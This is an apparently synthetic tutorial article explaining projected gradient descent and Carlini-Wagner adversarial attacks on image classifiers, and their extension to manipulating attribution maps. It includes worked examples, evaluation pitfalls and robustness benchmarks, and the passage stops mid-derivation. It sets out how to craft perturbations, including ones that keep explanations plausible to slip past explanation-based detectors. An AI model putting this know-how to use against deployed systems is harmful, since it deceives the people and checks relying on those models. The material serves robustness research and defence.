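# Projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner attacks, and their use against explanations instead of class labels

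## What are adversarial examples and attributions, and why would anyone attack an explanation?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. An attribution is a number representing how much one feature of an input (a pixel, or one field of a loan application) contributed to the model's output. Together, the attributions of all the features form an attribution map, which is commonly used to explain a prediction to a person. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers had shown by 2004 that they could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently used gradient-based optimisation to fool neural networks. Two attacks of this kind, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, have become standard. Both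 use optimisation to search for a small change that produces a wrong label, so an attacker can also include the attribution map in the objective. Researchers started doing this in about 2017.

### Classifiers, logits and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and assigns it one of several labels. For a grey-scale image the numbers are pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into positive numbers that sum to 1 and can serve as probabilities:

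$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) become probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). A class's margin is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so the first class here has a margin of 1. To change the predicted label, an attacker has to push that margin below zero.

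A model with three features is small enough to work through by hand. Let its score be

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 0.4$$

with every feature between 0 and 1, and let the label be positive when $f(x) > 0$ and negative otherwise. (With only two classes a single score is enough, and $f$ plays the part of the margin of the positive class.) At the input $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4)$ the score is $1.0 - 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.6$, so the label is positive. Now add the perturbation $\delta = (-0.3, 0.4, 0)$. The new input $x' = x + \delta = (0.2, 0.6, 0.4)$ has a score of $-0.4$, and the label flips.

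In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and looks for a nearby input that the model gives that label. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, but the difference is large on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

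### How big is a change?

Whether $x'$ above deserves to be called an adversarial example depends on whether $\delta$ counts as small, and that requires a way of measuring it. Almost all the work in this area uses one of three norms, here with their values for $\delta = (-0.3, 0.4, 0)$:

- The $L_0$ norm is the number of features that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, since doubling $\delta$ leaves it the same, but the name has stuck.)
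- The $L_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.
- The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one feature: 0.4.

An attacker, or a researcher acting as one, chooses a norm and a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest perturbation allowed under that norm. The choice of norm matters a lot. Turning one black pixel white in a 100 × 100 grey-scale image is a perturbation of size 1 under all three norms. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 also gives an $L_2$ norm of 1, but the $L_0$ norm is 10,000 and the $L_\infty$ norm is 0.01. The first change leaves a white dot, while the second is probably invisible. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such metric perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. Outside images, a numerically small change to the features of a network connection or a program file may also produce features that no real connection or file could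 have.

### Five ways of explaining a prediction

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a reference input $r$, which they call a baseline. Their reasoning is that people who assign credit or blame to a cause implicitly compare with a situation where the cause is absent. For an image classifier the usual reference is an all-black image. Some of the methods below need a reference and some don't. Those that do generally have a property called completeness, meaning that the attributions $\phi_i$ sum to the output at the input minus the output at the reference:

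$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(r)$$

Completeness ties the map to the score, which constrains anyone who wants to move one without the other.

The simplest explanation is the gradient. It is the slope of the class score with respect to each feature, often with the sign dropped:

$$\phi_i = \left| \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

For the three-feature model this gives (2, 1, 0.5) at every input, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. Gradients take little compute to calculate, but they don't satisfy completeness and can miss features that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output.

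Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat-function example, with $r = 0$, half of the line has slope 1 and half has slope 0, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output. Completeness holds in general because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the slope along a path gives the change in the function's value from one end to the other. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral.

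SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Features join one at a time, and each receives the change in output at the moment it joins, averaged over every possible order:

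$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The awkward part is what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to set absent features to their values in a fixed reference $r$. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ the formula then collapses to $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, so with the zero vector as reference the SHAP values of the three-feature example are (1.0, −0.2, 0.2). They sum to 1.0, which is $f(x) - f(0) = 0.6 - (-0.4)$, as completeness requires. (Integrated gradients gives the same three numbers here.) With (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) as the reference they become (0, 0.3, −0.05), and the feature that looked most important gets no credit at all, for the same model and the same input. Another option is to average over many references, or over the data points that share the known features,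 and these also give different values when features are correlated. So "the SHAP values" of a prediction aren't pinned down until someone has stated how absence works.

Exact SHAP values need a number of evaluations that doubles with each added feature, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put out of reach beyond about 20 features. GradientSHAP is the usual gradient-based approximation for neural networks. The underlying formula is the expected gradients of Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, which averages integrated gradients over references drawn from the data distribution $D$:

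$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Each sample uses one random reference and one random point on the line between it and the input. The full average satisfies completeness, with the average output over the references in place of $f(r)$, but a finite sample does so only approximately. The full average is also not quite the same quantity as SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a zero reference. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the variable that limits the output, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. GradientSHAP with that single reference would give the same result as integrated gradients. An attacker who optimises against GradientSHAP is therefore attacking a slightly different quantity from exact SHAP.

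Class activation mapping (CAM) applies to image networks with a particular structure. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The network averages every grid down to one number and then computes the class scores as weighted sums of those numbers. Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), apply the same weights to the grids before the averaging, which yields a map of where the evidence for a class sits:

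$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{k,c}\, a_k(i,j)$$

Here $a_k(i,j)$ is the value of grid $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $w_{k,c}$ is the grid's weight for class $c$. A popular extension, Grad-CAM, gets the weights from gradients, so it works on other architectures. The grid is much coarser than the image and has to be stretched to fit it, so CAM maps don't satisfy completeness at the pixel level.

The remaining methods search for a mask. Fong and Vedaldi introduced the idea in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017): find the smallest part of the image whose removal most lowers the class score. With $m_i = 1$ for a pixel that stays and $m_i = 0$ for one that noise or blur $b$ replaces, the search is

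$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\ f_c\big(m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot b\big) + \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\lambda$ sets how heavily deletions count. The deleted region is the explanation. A faster variant called RTS trains a second network to predict the mask in one pass. Neither satisfies completeness, since a mask marks a region and doesn't divide up a score.

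These methods often produce different explanations even without an attack. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Comparing two maps

Any claim that an attack changed an explanation, or left it alone, relies on a measure of similarity. Four are common:

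- $L_1$ distance: the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps, often divided by the number of pixels.
- Top-$k$ intersection: how many of the $k$ most important features the two maps have in common.
- Rank correlation (Spearman's): the correlation between the two orderings of the features, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
- Intersection over union: after a threshold has reduced each map to a set of highlighted features, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the combined set.

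These measures can disagree badly. The perturbation $\delta = (-0.3, 0.4, 0)$ moved the three-feature example from a positive to a negative label, and with a zero reference it changes the SHAP values from (1.0, −0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, −0.6, 0.2). The $L_1$ distance is 1.0, equal to the sum of the original values. But the order of the features from highest to lowest is $x_1, x_3, x_2$ in both cases, so the rank correlation is 1. If features are ranked by absolute value instead, the top feature switches from $x_1$ to $x_2$, so the top-1 intersection is zero. With a threshold of 0.3 on absolute value, the highlighted set grows from $\{x_1\}$ to $\{x_1, x_2\}$, and the intersection over union is one half. A result that relies on only one of these measures therefore deserves some suspicion.

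### Two aims, two motives

An explanation-changing attack alters the attribution map and keeps the predicted label. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit the first such attack to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, who state the problem as

$$\max_\delta\ \mathcal{D}\big(\phi(x),\ \phi(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted label}$$

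where $\mathcal{D}$ is some measure of dissimilarity between maps. Their motivating case is a doctor with a pathology image that a model has correctly classified as malignant. The doctor consults the map to decide where to take a biopsy, and a manipulated image sends the needle to the wrong place. One might ask why an attacker who can tamper with the image wouldn't simply flip the diagnosis. The answer Ghorbani and colleagues offer is stealth: the label is still right, so there is less to notice. They also point out that systematic measurement errors could do similar damage with no attacker involved.

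Baniecki and Biecek add audits and bail decisions to the settings where a misleading explanation could do harm. An auditor is perhaps the more plausible victim, because a company under audit has full access to its model and an obvious interest in how the model's reasoning appears. But the company could also tamper with the model itself, so it may not need to perturb inputs.

An explanation-preserving attack instead changes the label while keeping the map close to the original or to another map the attacker chooses. The motive is to get past a person or program that inspects explanations. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) observed that an ordinary adversarial image tends to produce an attribution map visibly different from the clean image's, which makes the map useful for detecting attacks (some detectors use SHAP values this way). An attacker who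 expects such a check wants an input $x'$ that meets three conditions: the classifier assigns it the target label, the explanation method returns the target map, and the perturbation is imperceptible. In deployment, the checker usually wouldn't have the clean image for comparison, so the attacker would need only a map that looks plausible for the wrong label. This could be easier than reproducing the original map.

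Most of these attacks assume white-box access, where the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only outputs. When the target is an explanation, white-box access must also cover the explanation method, including details such as the reference. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption by arguing that an attacker with only query access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the real one. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument, but an attacker targeting explanations must also reproduce the explanation method. They suggest deriving one from the substitute model but left the black-box case to later work. NIST gives a more modest reason for studying white-box attacks, which is to test systems against the worst possible adversary. Its evidence from the field suggests that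 real attackers often use simpler methods. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

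## How does projected gradient descent find an adversarial example?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box attack in which the attacker fixes the budget $\varepsilon$ in advance and then searches inside it for the perturbation that does the most damage to the prediction. The usual measure of damage is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability $p_y$ that the model gives to the correct label $y$:

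$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

This loss is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, and it rises without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x + \delta,\ y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The perturbations within the budget form a norm ball. Under the $L_2$ norm this is an ordinary ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and under $L_\infty$ it is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. For a deep network the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball and no formula gives the highest one, so the attacker starts somewhere and climbs. (It still counts as descent, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

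### The one-step attack

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient $\nabla_x L$, moving every feature by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. It can ignore the gradient's magnitudes because an $L_\infty$ limit applies to each feature separately, so moving an unimportant feature less doesn't let the others move further. An attack can lower the score of a linear model with weights $w_i$ by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, and FGSM achieves exactly that. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) confirms that FGSM is the best possible $L_\infty$ attack on linear and logistic regression.

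An invisible change can have a large effect because the same sum adds up small changes across many pixels. In a 10,000-pixel image where every weight has size 0.01, changing each pixel by 0.01 moves the score by 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to be fooled in the same way. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

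But a network is only roughly linear, and only over short distances, so the slope at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the ball. An iterative attack addresses this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with an iterative version in 2016. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave PGD the form that became standard.

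### The algorithm

1. Choose a random starting point $x^0$ inside the norm ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. Move every feature by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If the new point lies outside the ball, project it back, meaning replace it with the nearest point inside.
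5. Clip every feature to its valid range, such as 0 to 1 for pixels.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of iterations.
7. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget permits. The attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong label.

With $\Pi$ standing for the projection and clipping together, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

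Both common projections are cheap. For $L_\infty$ the attacker cuts each feature's change back to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and for $L_2$ shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(\delta_i, -\varepsilon),\ \varepsilon\big) \qquad\qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\right)$$

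With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the first rule changes the perturbation $(-0.3, 0.4, 0)$ to $(-0.2, 0.2, 0)$. The second rule multiplies the original perturbation by $0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4$ and gives $(-0.12, 0.16, 0)$. In step 3, an $L_2$ attacker also moves along the gradient divided by its length instead of along the gradient's signs.

The search continues after the point reaches the edge of the ball. In Haldar and Song's description, which assumes infinitely small steps, a point on the surface of an $L_2$ ball slides along the surface until the gradient points straight outwards. In an $L_\infty$ cube, a feature that has reached its limit stops changing while the others keep changing.

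For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired wrong label $k$ and reverses the sign of the step, so that the loss for $k$ goes down:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t - \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, k)\big)\Big)$$

The step size and the number of steps have to suit the budget $\varepsilon$. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps as the general choice of step size. Starting from the clean input, steps of that size can reach the edge of an $L_\infty$ ball but not cross it, so the projection changes nothing. Mądry and colleagues let the steps add up to more than the budget. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

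An attacker can use a loss computed from an attribution map, because the procedure doesn't require the loss to measure classification error. PGD can also be used on models that aren't classifiers. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used untargeted PGD to perturb images that two open vision-language models were asked questions about, and both models became less accurate.

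### A worked example

The three-feature model has weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and its score at the original input is 0.6. The attack has an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$, and for simplicity it starts from the clean input. The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of its gradient are opposite to those of the weights, $(-1, +1, -1)$. Each full step lowers the score by $0.1 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35$.

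| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| After step 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| After step 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Step 3, before projection | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| Step 3, after projection | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.10 |

The label flips at step 2. By then every feature has changed by the maximum allowed amount, so the projection cancels step 3 and any later step. FGSM with the same budget would reach this corner of the cube in one step. Because the model is linear, PGD would also end up there from any random start, given enough steps. On a neural network, different starts can lead to different local maxima.

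PGD lowers the score as far as it can within the budget, rather than finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In this example, an $L_\infty$ change of $0.6 / 3.5 \approx 0.171$ already reaches the boundary between the labels, but the attack uses the full 0.2. Under $L_2$, the score falls fastest along the weight vector, and the boundary is $0.6 / \sqrt{5.25} \approx 0.262$ away. An $L_2$ budget of 0.2 can lower the score only to about 0.14, so no adversarial example exists within it.

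### Is PGD as strong as a gradient-based attack can be?

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. They took five examples from the test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the cube, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better peaks than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary ("first-order" means using slopes but not curvature).

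I think this evidence shows only that runs of PGD agree with one another, which is a narrower claim than the word "universal" suggests. A different loss or a different rule for the steps might still give a better result, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

If PGD does come close to the worst case, it can also serve as a training tool. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of a robust model with parameters $\theta$ as a min-max problem:

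$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\ y)\right]$$

In adversarial training, the inner part is the attack and the outer part is training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such updates reduce the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

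The resulting accuracies depended on how hard the attacker tried:

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

For comparison, FGSM cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. With 40 steps on MNIST, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so points with tightly clustered losses can evidently fall on both sides of the decision boundary.

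Training on FGSM examples would take much less computation, but the network can learn to resist only that single-step attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with a budget of 12/255 correctly classified 80% of clean images but 0% of images under a stronger attack.

### How PGD can make a model look safer than it is

Any adversarial example that PGD finds is real, but a failed search does little to show that none exists. In formal terms, the loss that PGD reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). The accuracy left after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robustness, and a poorly run attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

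Badly chosen steps are one cause of weak PGD attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with each of seven fixed step sizes. The loss tended to level off below the best achievable value whatever the step size, so a large number of iterations is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

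The loss function can do more harm. The gradient of the cross-entropy in terms of the logits $z_i$ is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose a model's logits are (2, 1, 0) and its owner multiplies them all by 200. The predictions stay the same, but in single-precision arithmetic the top probability now rounds to exactly 1 and the others to 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't change the input. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

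This kind of vanishing gradient is one case of gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't help an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. For example, if the owner of the three-feature model rounds every input to the nearest tenth before scoring it, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't find a direction to step in. But rounding doesn't change the adversarial input from the worked example, $(0.3, 0.4, 0.2)$, which still scores −0.10.

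Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference that year and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of them completely and one partially, with a different technique for each cause:

- Where an operation such as rounding has no useful slope, the attacker runs it normally in the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. In the rounding example, treating the operation as if it did nothing recovers the original attack exactly.
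- Where the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Where the defence runs a long inner loop that makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking. Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Other researchers then began treating the absence of these signs as proof of robustness, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False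 Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case of masking.

### Automatic steps and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein responded with Auto-PGD, which the evaluator does not have to tune. It starts with a large step size of $2\varepsilon$ to explore the ball and reviews progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved and the step size has not changed since then, the algorithm returns to the best point so far and halves the step size to refine the result.

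They also replaced the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin of the correct class, which the Carlini-Wagner attack also uses. Dividing by another gap between logits makes the loss immune to rescaling: it is −0.5 for logits of (2, 1, 0), and still −0.5 after multiplication by 200. (It needs at least three classes.)

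Changing the loss mattered more than changing how the attack takes its steps. Across 43 models, the strongest version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the DLR loss.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, a targeted Auto-PGD on DLR, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. Some of Croce and Hein's results show why one attack isn't enough (the figures are the percentages of images still classified correctly):

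| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al., CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon et al., CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang et al., CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Mądry et al., MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

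Mądry and colleagues' models scored only a point or two lower than in the original evaluation, so PGD had come close to the worst case found for them since. On MNIST the gradient-free attack did best, which is one of the warning signs and hints at mild masking. The Pang model looked nearly invulnerable when attacked with the cross-entropy loss but had no robustness. Across 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

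### Where the best defended models stand

AutoAttack is still the standard test on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for defended image classifiers. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model there was 73.71% accurate under attack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model and 0% for an undefended one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the top model on 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's 98 defended models in this category all date from 2018 to 2024, and that on clean images they are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design.

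Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness when a defence happens to interfere with it. Another entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which Bunzel reports as the best figure. When evaluators adapted the attack by replacing that operation with a smooth approximation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

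RobustBench has no MNIST category, but in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison the best MNIST model kept 93.96% accuracy under attack at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Its developers had trained it for provable guarantees, and a verification method proved that no attack within this budget could reduce its accuracy below 93.32%, so a stronger attack could lower it only slightly further.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has much more room to improve, though probably not to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from models of different sizes to predict that it would level off near 90%. They estimated that people would also score about 90% on the same perturbed images, because the attack sometimes changes a picture so much that the original label no longer fits. With current training methods, matching human accuracy would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end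 AI chips.

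## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack find a small perturbation?

The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack turns PGD's question around. PGD takes a budget $\varepsilon$ and looks for the most damaging perturbation inside it. C&W takes a wrong label $t$ and looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model give that label:

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \text{ gets label } t \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

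Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call these two families fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. A PGD run at a budget of 8/255 measures the model's accuracy under attack at that budget only. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for every image, and the share of images with a distance above $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy at $\varepsilon$. If the distances for four images are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the same run gives an accuracy of 50% at a budget of 0.3 and 25% at 0.5. As with PGD, these accuracies are upper bounds.

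### Turning the label condition into a penalty

The condition on the label is difficult to handle because it is either true or false, so it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. In 2013, in one of the first attacks on neural networks, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a loss term and minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance and the cross-entropy loss for the target label. Carlini and Wagner kept this approach but reconsidered each part of it.

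They start with a function $g$ that is zero or negative exactly when the model gives label $t$, and add it to the size of the perturbation as a penalty:

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot g(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant $c > 0$ sets the weight of the label penalty relative to the size of the perturbation. If $c$ is too small, the optimiser minimises the total by barely changing the input, which leaves the penalty in place. If $c$ is too large, the penalty dominates and the optimiser does little to keep the perturbation small.

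The penalty they settled on uses the logits $z_i$:

$$g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the negative of the target class's margin. For logits of (2, 1, 0) and the second class as target, $g$ is 1, and it falls as the target's logit rises relative to the others. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, the penalty is constant and only the size term has a gradient, so the optimiser stops pushing towards the target. $\kappa$ therefore controls how confidently the model errs. *DASH* (2025) gives 0 as the usual choice, which requires only a tie.

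### Keeping the pixels valid

The remaining constraint is that every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. One option is to clip the pixels after each step, as PGD does, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Another is to clip inside the objective, but then the slope is zero for a pixel that drifts far past 1, so the optimiser gets no signal to bring the pixel back.

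Carlini and Wagner's third option is a change of variables. They write each pixel of the new image as

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(u_i) + 1\big)$$

and search over $u$ instead of $\delta$. Since tanh takes any real number to a value between −1 and 1, every $u$ gives a valid image. (A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite $u$, so they adjust the factor of ½ very slightly.) The full $L_2$ attack is then a problem with no constraints at all:

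$$\min_u\ \Big\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(u) + 1) - x \Big\rVert_2^2 + c \cdot g\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(u) + 1)\Big)$$

Any gradient-based optimiser can be used for this problem. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size of each variable to its recent gradients. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam converged much faster. To avoid poor local minima, the attack can also start from several random points that are no further from the original input than the best adversarial example found so far.

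The resulting changes can be so small that rounding each pixel to the nearest of its 256 storable levels can undo the attack. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel at a time until the attack worked again.

### Searching for c

No single $c$ suits every image, so the attack repeats the optimisation with different values of $c$, chosen by binary search. If a run succeeds, the next one uses a smaller $c$, and if it fails, a larger one. On MNIST, runs with $c$ below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while runs with $c$ above 1 always succeeded but found larger perturbations. For 70% of images, the smallest $c$ that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best from any $c$, and for 98% of images it was within 30%.

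The three-feature model shows the mechanism. Its score $f$ is the margin of the positive class, so with $\kappa = 0$ the penalty for reaching the negative label is $\max(f(x + \delta), 0)$. While the score is positive, setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

$$2\delta + cw = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \delta = -\frac{c\,w}{2}$$

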